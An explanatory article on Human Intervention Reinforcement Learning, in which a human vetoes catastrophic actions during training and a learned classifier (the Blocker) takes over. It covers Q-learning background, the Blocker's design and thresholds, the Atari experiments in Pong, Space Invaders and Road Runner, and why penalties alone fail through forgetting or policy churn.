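# Human blocking of catastrophic actions during reinforcement learning, and classifiers trained to imitate the human

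## Learning by trial and error when some errors are unacceptable

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers use it to teach programs to play video games and control robots, and to improve large language models after their initial training. The program learns that a choice is bad by making it and scoring poorly. This is harmless in a video game, where the player can start again, but a program learning to drive on a public road could kill somebody by making a bad choice.

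Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning, or HIRL, is a scheme for training reinforcement learning programs without a single catastrophic mistake. A person watches the program as it trains and blocks disastrous actions before they take effect. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, then learns to imitate the person's decisions and takes over the watching. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues named the scheme and tested it on Atari games.

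### Agents, rewards and policies

In a car that learns to drive itself, the learning program is the agent, and the road, traffic and pedestrians are its environment. At each moment the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, with details such as the car's speed, the position of the kerb and who is crossing. It then picks an action, such as braking or turning the wheel. The action leads to a new state and a reward, a single number such as +1 for every ten metres of progress towards the destination. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over the whole trip.

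Researchers usually write this down as a Markov decision process, a list of five items (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of possible states and A the set of possible actions. T gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

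r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. For a real car this is a simplification, because a single camera image does not show the child who ran behind a parked van two seconds ago.

Murphy's (2024) survey *Reinforcement Learning* sorts methods partly by what the agent learns. A model-based agent learns T and R, a working description of how the environment behaves, and uses it to plan. A model-free agent instead learns directly how much reward to expect from each action, or which actions to prefer.

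### Why a model-free agent has to cause harm first

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, makes the difficulty easy to see. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each time it takes an action, receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

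The number η sets how large a correction the agent makes, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the car has never driven at a pedestrian. Whether the designer set the penalty for a collision at −1,000 or −1,000,000, it doesn't enter the calculation until a collision happens. The designer could start the estimates for dangerous actions very low, but that would require knowing beforehand which actions are dangerous in which states, which is what the agent was supposed to learn.

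An agent that uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates can apply what it learns in one case to similar ones. Saunders and colleagues therefore say that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action or a similar one. An accident still has to happen first, and one may not be enough. In an interview, *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that an agent of this type would have to run over a person and receive the penalty "a large number of times" before it learned.

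Some methods can learn from actions that another policy chose, and Murphy lists human demonstrations as one possible source. To learn about collisions this way, an agent needs data in which another policy or a person collided.

Model-based agents may be an exception. Saunders and colleagues compare them to chemists, who know to avoid certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. An agent that had learned a good model by exploring safe situations could in principle predict a disaster it had never caused. However, the model would have to be accurate about situations the agent had never experienced, and the 2017 experiments used only model-free agents.

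### Which errors count as catastrophic

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. In their driving example, a car that drives too slowly is suboptimal because it earns less reward than it could, but people can tolerate this while the car learns. Hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic because it is unacceptable at any stage of training. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues had made the same distinction a few months earlier in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where they defined a catastrophic action as one whose cost is orders of magnitude worse than that of other actions, so that the agent should never take it.

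The 2017 definition lets the person watching decide what counts as catastrophic instead of giving a formula for harm, partly because hand-written rules for recognising danger do not scale to complex settings where accidents take many forms. Safety therefore depends on that person's judgement and attention. A collision is still unacceptable if the overseer looks away and fails to prevent it. The definition applies to an action in a particular state, because accelerating is harmless on an empty motorway but may be catastrophic at a crossing.

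Safety here means that the agent never takes a catastrophic action during training. An agent that has a few accidents early on does not meet this standard, even if those accidents make it a better driver later, and neither does an agent with a low average accident rate.

### Catastrophes with early and late causes

A human veto only helps if it comes early enough to prevent the catastrophe. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a car approaching an obstacle very slowly can brake at the last second and still avoid a collision. Saunders and colleagues call such a catastrophe locally avoidable, meaning that changing the action just before it happens still averts it.

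A car going too fast for the distance left will hit an obstacle however hard it brakes, because the decisive mistake came earlier. Saunders and colleagues call this kind of delayed catastrophe "non-local". They note that in the video game Pong, where two players bat a ball back and forth, the error that loses a point often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

Both types of catastrophe can involve the same kind of harm. In the car example, the obstacle is the same and only the speed differs. The distinction matters because it changes what the overseer has to know. To stop a locally avoidable catastrophe, the overseer needs to see that it is imminent and supply an action that averts it, but needs no skill at the task. Stopping a delayed one requires recognising the danger while the situation still looks ordinary, which takes a much better understanding of the environment. Saunders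 and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments and expected their scheme to be more useful for those.

### Why penalties, simulation and imitation fall short

Having a person watch every step is laborious, so it is worth asking whether something cheaper would do.

A designer could attach an enormous penalty to catastrophic actions and let the agent learn from it, but the agent would have to cause at least one catastrophe to receive the penalty. Even if a few early accidents were acceptable, the rate may not then fall to zero, as Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) explain in *Trial without Error*, a short conference version of the work. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience no longer contains any. As the neural network keeps adjusting to this new experience, it loses what it had learned about the danger, and eventually the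 agent tries the action again. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, though the term does not refer to catastrophic actions. In Pong, an agent with penalties alone never stopped causing catastrophes.

When an agent trains in a simulator, its mistakes there hurt nobody. For this to work reliably, the simulator has to resemble the real world closely, and the agent has to be able to apply what it learned in the simulator to the real world. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues thought both would need advances. They thought people would be particularly hard to simulate, because people change their strategy in response to the system they are dealing with. Tasks that involve people are also the ones where safety matters most. Murphy now includes large language models among the ways of building a model of the world, so simulating people may be easier than it was. But wherever the simulator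 differs from the real world, the agent can still make errors once it leaves the simulator.

The agent could also begin by copying a human who performs the task safely. Saunders and colleagues agree that this is a far safer start than random behaviour, especially when the human knows a way of doing the task that is easy to learn and stays well clear of danger. But the copy is never exact, and any deviation from the human's behaviour can be unsafe. If the agent then improves through reinforcement learning, it may also learn catastrophic behaviour that was not in the demonstrations. Saunders and colleagues regard imitation as a complement to human vetoes, not a replacement.

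The remaining option is human oversight. Companies already put safety drivers in self-driving cars, and a licensed driver sits beside a learner. Saunders and colleagues called human oversight the only current means of avoiding *all* accidents in complex real-world domains. This seems to overstate what humans can do, since Saunders himself said in the *Q&A with William Saunders* that a safety driver can find it difficult to detect a problem and intervene in time. But he also saw an advantage in human oversight, which is that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best action. An overseer may therefore be able to tell whether an action is safe without being able to specify the best one.

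### Where the idea came from

Saunders and colleagues had in mind training runs of around 100 million steps, too many for a person to watch. The proposal to have a classifier take over from the human dates from January 2017, when Abel and colleagues, including Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans, described it as one use of a more general framework. In this framework, a "protocol program" between the agent and its environment can change the states the agent sees, the actions that reach the environment and the rewards that come back. It needs no access to the agent's inner workings, so the same program can work with very different learning algorithms.

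A small grid world containing pits of lava illustrates the veto. Falling into a pit carries a reward of −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human blocks the move, and the agent stays where it is and receives a penalty at least as bad as the one for falling in. The protocol program stores the state and action together. In a world this small, the list of stored vetoes can become complete, and the human can stop supervising once the agent has attempted each catastrophic action once.

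A list doesn't work when the agent sees camera images, because the same image almost never appears twice. For such cases, Abel and colleagues proposed in an appendix that a classifier replace the list. The human keeps vetoing until there are enough labelled examples, then trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. The human collects more examples until the classifier passes the test, and the classifier then replaces the human.

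In their own test, Abel and colleagues used a short program in place of the human and the learned classifier. The agent played Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, and they defined it as catastrophic for the paddle to exceed a speed limit. The program checked the speed and blocked catastrophic actions. Over 16 trials, the agent without this protection nearly caught up in average performance by the end of 400,000 actions, but its total reward over the whole period was around five times worse. Blocking did not appear to harm learning. Abel and colleagues did not test whether a classifier could learn a person's vetoes well enough, and they expected this to be difficult. The human might have to watch for a very long time, and the classifier would have to recognise every catastrophic action even though the situations it met would keep changing as the agent learned.

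In July 2017 Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans reported the missing test, with Saunders and Sastry as the overseers. They called the classifier the Blocker. Evans's slides on the project, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, list Abel among the collaborators, so the two papers are best read as stages of one piece of work. The conference version, a three-page extended abstract, followed in July 2018 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. It gives too favourable a picture on its own because it covers Pong and Space Invaders, where the scheme prevented every catastrophe, but leaves out Road Runner, where it did not.

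The scheme raises the question of whether a person can veto actions for a few hours, then hand over to a classifier, the Blocker, without a single catastrophe. This would require a very reliable Blocker. Suppose that after the handover the agent attempts 1,000 catastrophic actions, and the Blocker catches each one with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 95% chance, the Blocker could miss no more than about one attempt in 20,000.

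## How the human veto and the learned blocker work

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent directly sends its action to the environment and receives the next state and reward from it. HIRL puts an overseer between the agent and the environment, at first a person and later the Blocker. The overseer can change the action before it reaches the environment and the reward before it reaches the agent.

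### One step of training

At each step the agent is in a state s, which in an Atari game is the picture on the screen, and proposes an action a. The human looks at both before the action takes effect and decides whether taking a in s would be catastrophic. Saunders and colleagues specify what happens next:

- If the action is acceptable, the environment receives a and moves to a new state s′. The agent receives s′ and the ordinary reward R(s, a).
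- If the action is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action a* to the environment instead, which moves to whatever state s′ follows from a*. The agent receives s′ and a penalty r*, which replaces the reward R(s, a*) that the safe action earned.

In an example from Evans's slides, the agent proposes "down" in two consecutive states. The human allows it in state 1, where it is harmless, but blocks it in state 2, where it would be catastrophic, and sends "up" instead. The human is therefore judging the action and the state together.

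The agent receives the penalty for proposing a, even though a never took effect. Without a penalty, the agent would collect the reward for a* every time it proposed a, and would have little reason to stop. The overseer could still prevent the harm by blocking a, but might miss one of the repeated attempts. Robotics researchers have since used the veto as a training signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that gives the agent a negative reward whenever a human starts to intervene. RLIF does not have to assume that the human's corrections are close to the best possible actions.

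At every step, the program stores the pair (s, a) and a label for whether the human blocked the action. If the action was blocked, the program also records a* and r*. The human does no separate labelling, because letting an action pass labels it as safe.

This saves work, but if the human misses a catastrophic action, the accident happens and the program also stores the action as "not blocked", so the Blocker later learns from a wrong example. In two of their three games, Saunders and colleagues went back over the recordings to correct the labels, partly by looking for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human. Evans suggests that the human block well before an action becomes dangerous. This leaves room for human error and may give the Blocker a simpler rule to learn, though it also stops some safe actions.

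### The veto in a grid world

In the lava grid of Abel and colleagues, each cell is identified by two digits, its column followed by its row. The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal, −200 for falling into lava, and 0 in all other cells. When the agent moves down from cell 34 to cell 33, the human allows the move. When it then tries to move right, into the lava at cell 43, the human sends no action to the environment, and the agent stays in cell 33 and receives a reward of −200 or lower. The agent cannot tell whether the human or the environment produced this result.

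Suppose this is a Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at zero, with a step size η of 0.5 and a discount factor γ of 0.9 (both invented). After the veto, it updates its estimate for moving right:

Q(33, right) ← 0 + 0.5 × [−200 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = −100

The other moves from cell 33 still have an estimate of 0, so the agent now prefers any of them to moving right. If it tries moving right again while exploring, a second veto lowers that move's estimate to −150. Without an overseer, the agent would also have reached an estimate of −100 after its first attempt, but it would have fallen into the lava.

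A list of vetoes is enough for a grid this small, since 25 cells with four moves each make only 100 pairs of state and action. An Atari screen has far too many possible states for a list. The Blocker receives a picture of 105 by 80 pixels in three colours, or 25,200 numbers, and the list would need a new entry whenever any one of them changed. A classifier can generalise from the stored vetoes to similar pictures.

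When a pair is missing from a list, the program can detect that the human has never judged it and could request a judgment. Replacing the list with a classifier loses this check, because a classifier scores every pair, including those unlike anything in its training data, and the score doesn't necessarily show which pairs are unfamiliar.

### The three phases

Saunders and colleagues ran the scheme in three phases:

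1. **Human oversight phase**, about 4.5 hours. An untrained agent starts to play, with the game slowed down so that a person can watch every frame and block catastrophic actions.
2. **Blocker training.** The researchers pause the game, train the Blocker on the stored labels and decide how high an action must score before the Blocker stops it.
3. **Blocker oversight phase**, 12 to 24 hours. The game runs at its usual speed and the agent goes on learning, with the Blocker in the human's place.

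The human can leave once the Blocker performs well enough on held-out examples. These come from the same hours of play as the training examples, when the agent was still a beginner, so a good result shows that the Blocker can copy the human's decisions about a beginner's mistakes. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations that the test does not cover (a distribution shift). Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further oversight when this happens, but their experiments had only one oversight phase.

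### What the Blocker is made of

The Blocker is a convolutional neural network, a type of network often used for images. It passes filters of three by three pixels across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Saunders and colleagues used two convolutional layers with four filters each for Pong, and four layers with 16 filters each for Space Invaders and Road Runner, where the dangers are harder to recognise.

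The picture alone doesn't determine whether an action is catastrophic, so the network also takes the agent's chosen action as an input. The action enters after the last convolutional layer as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the agent's choice. With four possible actions, "down" might be (0, 1, 0, 0). Two small layers of 10 or 20 units each then combine the picture and the action into a single number called a logit. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit z into a score p between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the human would probably have blocked the action.

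The Blocker receives a more detailed picture than the agent it oversees. In Pong and Road Runner, the agent received a greyscale image of 42 by 42 pixels. The Blocker also has no pooling layers, which many image networks use to summarise neighbouring pixels but which lose some precision about where things are. This seems sensible for games in which a few pixels can separate a safe move from a catastrophic one.

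Training adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss, a measure of how far its scores are from the human's decisions. For one example, the loss is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the human blocked the action and 0 otherwise, and log is the natural logarithm. If the human blocked an action and the Blocker gives it a score of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a score of 0.1 it is 2.3, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so the loss rises steeply when the Blocker is confident and wrong.

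Cross-entropy has two drawbacks as a loss for training the Blocker. Catastrophic actions are usually rare, and if the human blocked one action in a hundred, a Blocker that classified every action as safe would be right 99% of the time. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues therefore weighted the examples so that blocked and unblocked actions had equal total weight. Cross-entropy also gives the same penalty to a score of 0.1 for a catastrophic action as to a score of 0.9 for a safe one, although the first mistake may lead to an accident and the second only to an unnecessary block.

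### Choosing the threshold

The researchers correct for this after training by choosing a threshold. The Blocker stops any action that scores above it. With a lower threshold, the Blocker lets fewer catastrophic actions through (false negatives) but stops more safe ones (false positives).

As an invented example, suppose the Blocker has scored ten actions, of which four are catastrophic and six are safe:

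- Catastrophic: 0.97, 0.91, 0.62, 0.22
- Safe: 0.74, 0.48, 0.35, 0.15, 0.06, 0.02

| Threshold | Actions stopped | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The Blocker makes the fewest mistakes at thresholds of 0.80 and 0.50, two at each, but at both it lets at least one catastrophe through. At 0.20 it makes three mistakes but lets no catastrophe through, so this is the better choice for HIRL. At 0.01 it is just as safe, but it blocks everything, so the agent cannot learn the game. Saunders and colleagues describe starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until the agent can learn, and they report that this simple method was enough in their experiments.

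The threshold is reliable only for catastrophes like those in the examples used to set it. In the invented case, 0.20 works because the lowest-scoring catastrophe happened to score 0.22. If the agent later found a new kind of catastrophe that scored 0.10, the Blocker would let it through. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires a stricter check, which may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. This guarantee comes from a model of the environment that covers everything relevant to safety. The Blocker has no such model and was meant for settings where one is hard to write.

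A draft of the 2017 paper in Evans's slides plots one Blocker's scores during a game of Pong against the paddle's distance from a zone at the bottom of the screen. The overseers had defined entering this zone as catastrophic. The training data contained no frames at distances below 20, where the danger was greatest. The Blocker still blocked every "down" action there, though its scores fell as the paddle got closer to the zone. It also needlessly blocked most "up" actions at these distances, even though "up" would have moved the paddle away from the zone.

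### Finding a safe action to send instead

In the lava grid, the human can block a move by sending no action, because nothing changes until the grid receives one. Pong keeps running, so a blocked action must be replaced with another. Ideally, the Blocker would also learn which safe action the human would have chosen. Saunders and colleagues set aside this harder learning problem because they thought it unlikely to change their conclusions, and used two simpler methods instead.

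With fixed action replacement, the human decides beforehand which action the Blocker sends to the game in place of a blocked one. In Pong, the replacement is always "up". In Space Invaders, where the catastrophe is shooting one's own defensive barriers, the replacement is the agent's action with "fire" removed, so the agent still moves the same way. For a more complicated task, the human could write a table of replacements. The method is easy to check, but it requires a person to know a safe response to every danger in advance. It also prevents some of the Blocker's mistakes from affecting the game. If the Blocker wrongly blocks "up" in Pong, the game still receives "up", and the only effect is that the agent receives an undeserved penalty.

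With action pruning, which they used in Road Runner, the Blocker sends nothing to the environment when it rejects an action. The agent receives a penalty and has to choose again until it proposes an action that the Blocker accepts. This resembles the veto in the lava grid, where Abel and colleagues also return the agent to the same state and ask for another action. Nobody has to specify a safe action in advance, but the environment has to wait while the agent chooses, whereas a car on a road would keep moving.

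The game could also stall forever if the overseer rejected every possible action in some state, because the agent would keep proposing actions and collecting penalties. Saunders and colleagues prevent this by never letting the Blocker stop the action with the lowest score.

Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the Blocker gives "left" a score of 0.90, "up" 0.85, "down" 0.70 and "right" 0.45 (again invented). All four scores are above the threshold, so the Blocker lets through the action with the lowest score, "right", though in another state it would stop an action that scored 0.45. If every action really is dangerous, the Blocker cannot prevent a catastrophe. A catastrophe can also happen when a safe action exists but the Blocker has ranked it wrongly. If "down" were safe and "right" catastrophic, the Blocker would stop "down" and allow "right".

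An overseer that judges one action at a time may let the agent reach a state with no safe action, as when a car is already going too fast to stop. Later researchers therefore built blockers that look several steps ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues instead compute a program called a shield in advance from a written safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. As long as the model is accurate, the shield always leaves the agent at least one safe action.

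### After the human leaves

The Blocker must keep running after the human stops overseeing the agent. In HIRL, penalties reduce how often the agent attempts catastrophic actions, and the Blocker prevents harm by stopping the attempts that remain. An agent that explores will sometimes choose an action it has learned to avoid, and catastrophic forgetting can erase what it learned. Saunders and colleagues keep the Blocker fixed after its training, so it cannot forget in the same way while the agent keeps learning. Alshiekh and colleagues also keep their shield in place after training when they use penalties, because a penalty does not guarantee that the agent's final policy is free of unsafe actions.

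The Blocker uses only the picture and the proposed action, so it does not depend on how the agent learns. Saunders and colleagues point out that researchers often try several learning algorithms on one task, and could reuse a Blocker without having a person watch each new agent. In Pong, the same Blocker worked with several agents. The new agent must have the same actions and play in the same environment. Even then, it may reach situations that the original agent never did, and the Blocker may not be reliable there.

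Other researchers have since used a learned model to decide when to intervene on robots that train in the real world. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains the model to detect when a robot has stopped making progress and to help it recover. The paper aims to reduce slow, unproductive exploration, which it describes as a bigger problem in this setting than catastrophic failure. A missed intervention here wastes time, so the model does not need the near-perfect reliability that HIRL requires of the Blocker.

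HIRL also needs an environment slow enough for the human to look at the state, judge the proposed action and, if necessary, replace it before it takes effect. Saunders and colleagues say that this rules out tasks that are fast by nature. Software tasks can often be slowed down, as the Atari games were during the human oversight phase, but the agent may then take too long to learn.

People could instead review recordings afterwards, which Evans notes would also work for fast tasks. Reviewers could label many frames at once and play them backwards from an accident to find a subtle cause. However, the first accident of each kind would already have happened. Review could keep the number of catastrophes finite, but preventing all of them requires a person to intervene while the agent is acting.

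## Experiments with a human overseer in Pong and Space Invaders

Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games: Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. Researchers don't normally mind if an agent dies millions of times while learning these games, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each game to treat as catastrophic and required the agent to score well without ever causing it. Failures in these games hurt nobody, and the researchers can count every one.

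### The agents and their overseers

In Pong and Road Runner, the agent used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). A3C trains a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and the agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities. The network also estimates how much reward to expect. Training makes an action more probable if it leads to more reward than expected, and less probable if it leads to less. A3C updates the network every 20 steps and doesn't store old experience, so the agent learns only from what has just happened.

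In Space Invaders, the agent used Double DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network produces the estimates Q(s, a). The agent stored its last million steps in a replay buffer and trained on random samples of 32 steps. It normally took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picked one at random to keep exploring. All its actions were random at first, but the random share fell to 1% by step 1,250,000 and stayed there, so even a well-trained agent would sometimes fire by chance while standing under its own barriers.

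Saunders and Sastry watched each slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours (the paper's abstract says four) before the Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours. Both co-wrote the paper, so they knew exactly what to look for and had a strong interest in catching every case. A hired overseer would have to learn the rule from instructions and might lose concentration. The experiments therefore test what a Blocker can learn from careful overseers, but do not measure how often an ordinary overseer would make mistakes.

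### What counted as a catastrophe

Saunders and colleagues chose these outcomes:

- **Pong:** the agent's paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen. This does no harm in ordinary Pong, so the game itself gives the agent no reason to avoid it.
- **Space Invaders:** the agent shoots one of the barriers that protect it from enemy fire. A player might do this on purpose, to cut a slit and attack from behind it. The Double DQN agent did not appear to use this strategy, and blocking it did not harm the agent's performance.
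- **Road Runner:** the agent loses a life on Level 1, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

All three catastrophes are locally avoidable. The paddle can move up just before it would enter the zone, and the agent in Space Invaders can choose not to fire. All three also occur at the start of the game, so a person watching an untrained agent soon sees examples. In a game where some dangers appear only on higher levels, the person would have to wait until the agent was good enough to reach them.

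Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders that a classifier could easily learn. A programmer could probably have written a rule for them. In Pong, for example, the paddle's height alone shows whether it is in the catastrophe zone. The two games therefore test whether a Blocker can become reliable enough, after a few hours of human vetoes, to take over from the human. They don't test whether it can learn a judgement that nobody knows how to write down, which was the main reason for using a human.

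### Zero catastrophes in two games

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Under HIRL, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL reduced deaths but did not eliminate them.

The agents scored well, although blocking could have made the games harder to learn. When the overseer replaces an action, the game responds to something the agent did not choose. Saunders and colleagues compared HIRL with an agent that nobody blocked and saw no sign of this difficulty.

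The draft in Evans's slides reports that the blocked agent took longer to master Pong than an agent playing the ordinary game. The blocked agent also ended with a slightly lower score than the unblocked agent, because the Blocker stopped some safe moves.

According to the draft, the Blocker stopped every attempted catastrophe over ten million frames of Pong. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. The paper reports that the trained agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, which would make about 100 attempts. A Blocker that missed 3% of attempts at random would have a 5% chance of stopping all 100, so a miss rate much above 3% is unlikely. But a Blocker that missed 1% would have a 37% chance of stopping them all, so the result is compatible with a miss rate of 1%.

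The draft gives a higher rate of attempts, one in 10,000 frames, which would mean about 1,000 attempts and reduce the 3% to 0.3%. Even so, the experiment could not show that the Blocker missed fewer than one attempt in 20,000, if an overseer needed to know this. The calculation may be too pessimistic for Pong, because it treats the attempts as independent. If the agent always approaches the zone in much the same way, a Blocker that stops the first hundred attempts will probably stop the next hundred too.

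### Penalties without a veto

To test whether blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues trained a comparison agent without blocking after the initial period of human oversight. During that period, a human blocked the agent's catastrophic actions, as in HIRL. After the human left, the agent still received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped it from causing one. This setup favored penalties, since the agent had already learned from hours of blocked actions before it could cause a catastrophe.

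The penalties exceeded the best score of an agent without oversight, by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 points in Road Runner. Winning every point in a game of Pong gives a score of +21, so an agent could never gain by entering the zone. If the agent had estimated the consequences correctly, it would have stopped entering the zone altogether.

The agent entered the zone much less often than an agent with no oversight, but it never stopped. According to the draft, it caused hundreds of catastrophes in Pong. In the conference version by Saunders and colleagues, the graph's scale ends at 80 catastrophes, over about 16 million frames. The numbers differ, but in both versions the agent kept causing catastrophes long after it had learned to play.

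Space Invaders was a weaker test of penalties because Double DQN used reward clipping, which turns every reward into +1 or −1. Clipping keeps large rewards from disrupting training, but it also limits the penalty for a catastrophe to −1, the same size as the reward for shooting one invader. Suppose the agent shoots through its own barrier and, 20 steps later, hits two invaders that it would otherwise have missed. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the two hits are worth 2 × 0.99²⁰, or about 1.6. This is more than the penalty, so the agent has an incentive to shoot the barrier again.

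The scale of the Space Invaders graph runs to 180,000 catastrophes, compared with 80 for Pong. The conference version attributes the failure of penalties in general to catastrophic forgetting, but Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation only in Pong. In Space Invaders, the penalty may have failed because it was too small.

Clipping also makes the scores harder to compare. Saunders and colleagues report that HIRL agents improved faster than the penalised agents and earned much more reward overall. But the reward scale for Space Invaders goes down to −400, although the game never takes points away, so the plotted reward seems to include penalties. Some of HIRL's advantage may come from fewer penalties rather than better play. In the draft, Saunders and colleagues report that the two agents mastered Pong equally fast.

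### Why the agent in Pong kept trying

There are two obvious reasons why an agent might repeat a heavily penalized action. First, A3C picks its actions at random, so it will eventually take even a very improbable one. Second, each update changes the network and may make the catastrophic action probable again.

Saunders and colleagues separated these causes by removing each in turn and counting the catastrophes the HIRL agent attempted, all of which the Blocker stopped. They removed chance by making the agent always take its most probable action, and learning by setting the learning rate to zero, so that the network no longer changed.

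| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Continued learning accounts for most of the attempts. When the agent stopped learning but still chose at random, the rate fell from about one attempt in 83 episodes to about one in 333. The rate rose to about one in 13 when the agent kept learning but no longer chose at random. Chance must also play some part, because the rate reached zero only when the researchers removed both learning and chance.

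The more predictable agent attempted more catastrophes, possibly because an update sometimes makes the catastrophic action the most probable one. If that action's probability is then 0.3, an agent that samples actions according to their probabilities takes it about 30% of the time, while an agent that always takes the most probable action takes it every time.

After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. At 10⁻⁹, the agent would probably not try the action even once in ten million chances, but at 0.3 it would try it within a few. According to Evans's draft, the probability was usually close to the lower figure and rose periodically until the agent tried the action again.

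Stopping all learning therefore doesn't reliably make an agent safe. If the researchers had frozen the network while the probability was 0.3, the agent would have kept attempting the catastrophe. An agent that has stopped learning also can't improve at its task.

### The Sisyphean curse

Saunders and colleagues explained their result with earlier work by Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. Lipton and colleagues compare an agent that has to keep relearning the same danger because of catastrophic forgetting to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to push a boulder up a hill forever because it always rolls back down.

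They showed this with a very simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that rises from left to right, at a position between 0 and 1. At each step the agent moves the player 0.01 left or right, with random noise, and earns a reward equal to the player's position. If the player goes past either end, they fall off and the episode ends. The solution is to go right when the player is low on the hill and left when they are close to the top.

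An ordinary DQN agent soon found this solution but then lost it. The reward is higher towards the right, so in most of the agent's experience, going right is better. It learns to turn back only by falling from the top, and a successful agent almost never falls. As training continued, the agent began to go right from every position and fell off.

DQN agents store past experience in a replay buffer, but the buffer has a limited size, so new experience eventually pushes out the old falls. Lipton and colleagues point out that even an agent that kept everything would have the same problem, because the falls would make up a smaller and smaller share of what it trained on. A3C has no replay buffer, so the Pong agent no longer trained on visits to the zone once it had stopped going there.

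In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders said that this cycle repeats for as long as the agent is training, so the number of accidents has no limit. Under HIRL, the agent relearns the lesson from the penalty for a blocked attempt, without an accident.

Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy that partly resembles the Blocker. They trained a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a state would lead to a catastrophe within a few steps, and they stored its examples of danger separately so that new experience could not replace them. The agent loses reward for entering states with a high predicted risk. In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, however, they lost lives about as often as ordinary DQN agents, although they scored more points.

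A fear model has to learn from catastrophes that actually happen, whereas the Blocker learns from the human's vetoes. The fear model also changes only the reward, so an agent may still choose a dangerous action if the expected score is high enough.

### Is it really forgetting?

Setting the learning rate to zero stops every effect of learning at once, so the Pong experiment can't show that forgetting in Lipton's sense was the cause. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) describe another possibility in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. They found that a single update to a Double DQN agent on Atari games changed its preferred action in about 9% of states. In Pong, the figure was still about 5% late in training, when the agent was arguably playing perfectly.

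Schaul and colleagues then fixed the data the agents were learning from. If changing experience had caused the agents' preferences to change, this should have made the preferences more stable, but they changed about as much as before. Schaul and colleagues think the likely cause is noisy updates combined with a network in which every update can affect every state. On this view, an agent may return to a catastrophic action even if it still has examples of the danger to learn from.

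Consistent with this explanation, Lipton and colleagues found that training the agent more often on catastrophes it had already experienced gave no improvement over an ordinary DQN agent. However, Schaul and colleagues studied agents that learn values, as Double DQN does, and have only a preliminary hint that the same thing happens in agents like A3C.

Severe forgetting is also surprising in Pong. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) found that learning about one part of a game often makes an agent's predictions worse in other parts, but in Pong, learning at one score generally improved the predictions at other scores. They used ordinary Pong, with no forbidden zone, and compared different scores rather than different paddle positions, so their result doesn't show how long an agent remembers a zone it no longer visits.

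The Blocker has to stay whether the cause is forgetting or constant change in the network, so the distinction makes little practical difference for HIRL. It would matter more to somebody who wanted to replace the Blocker with a better memory.

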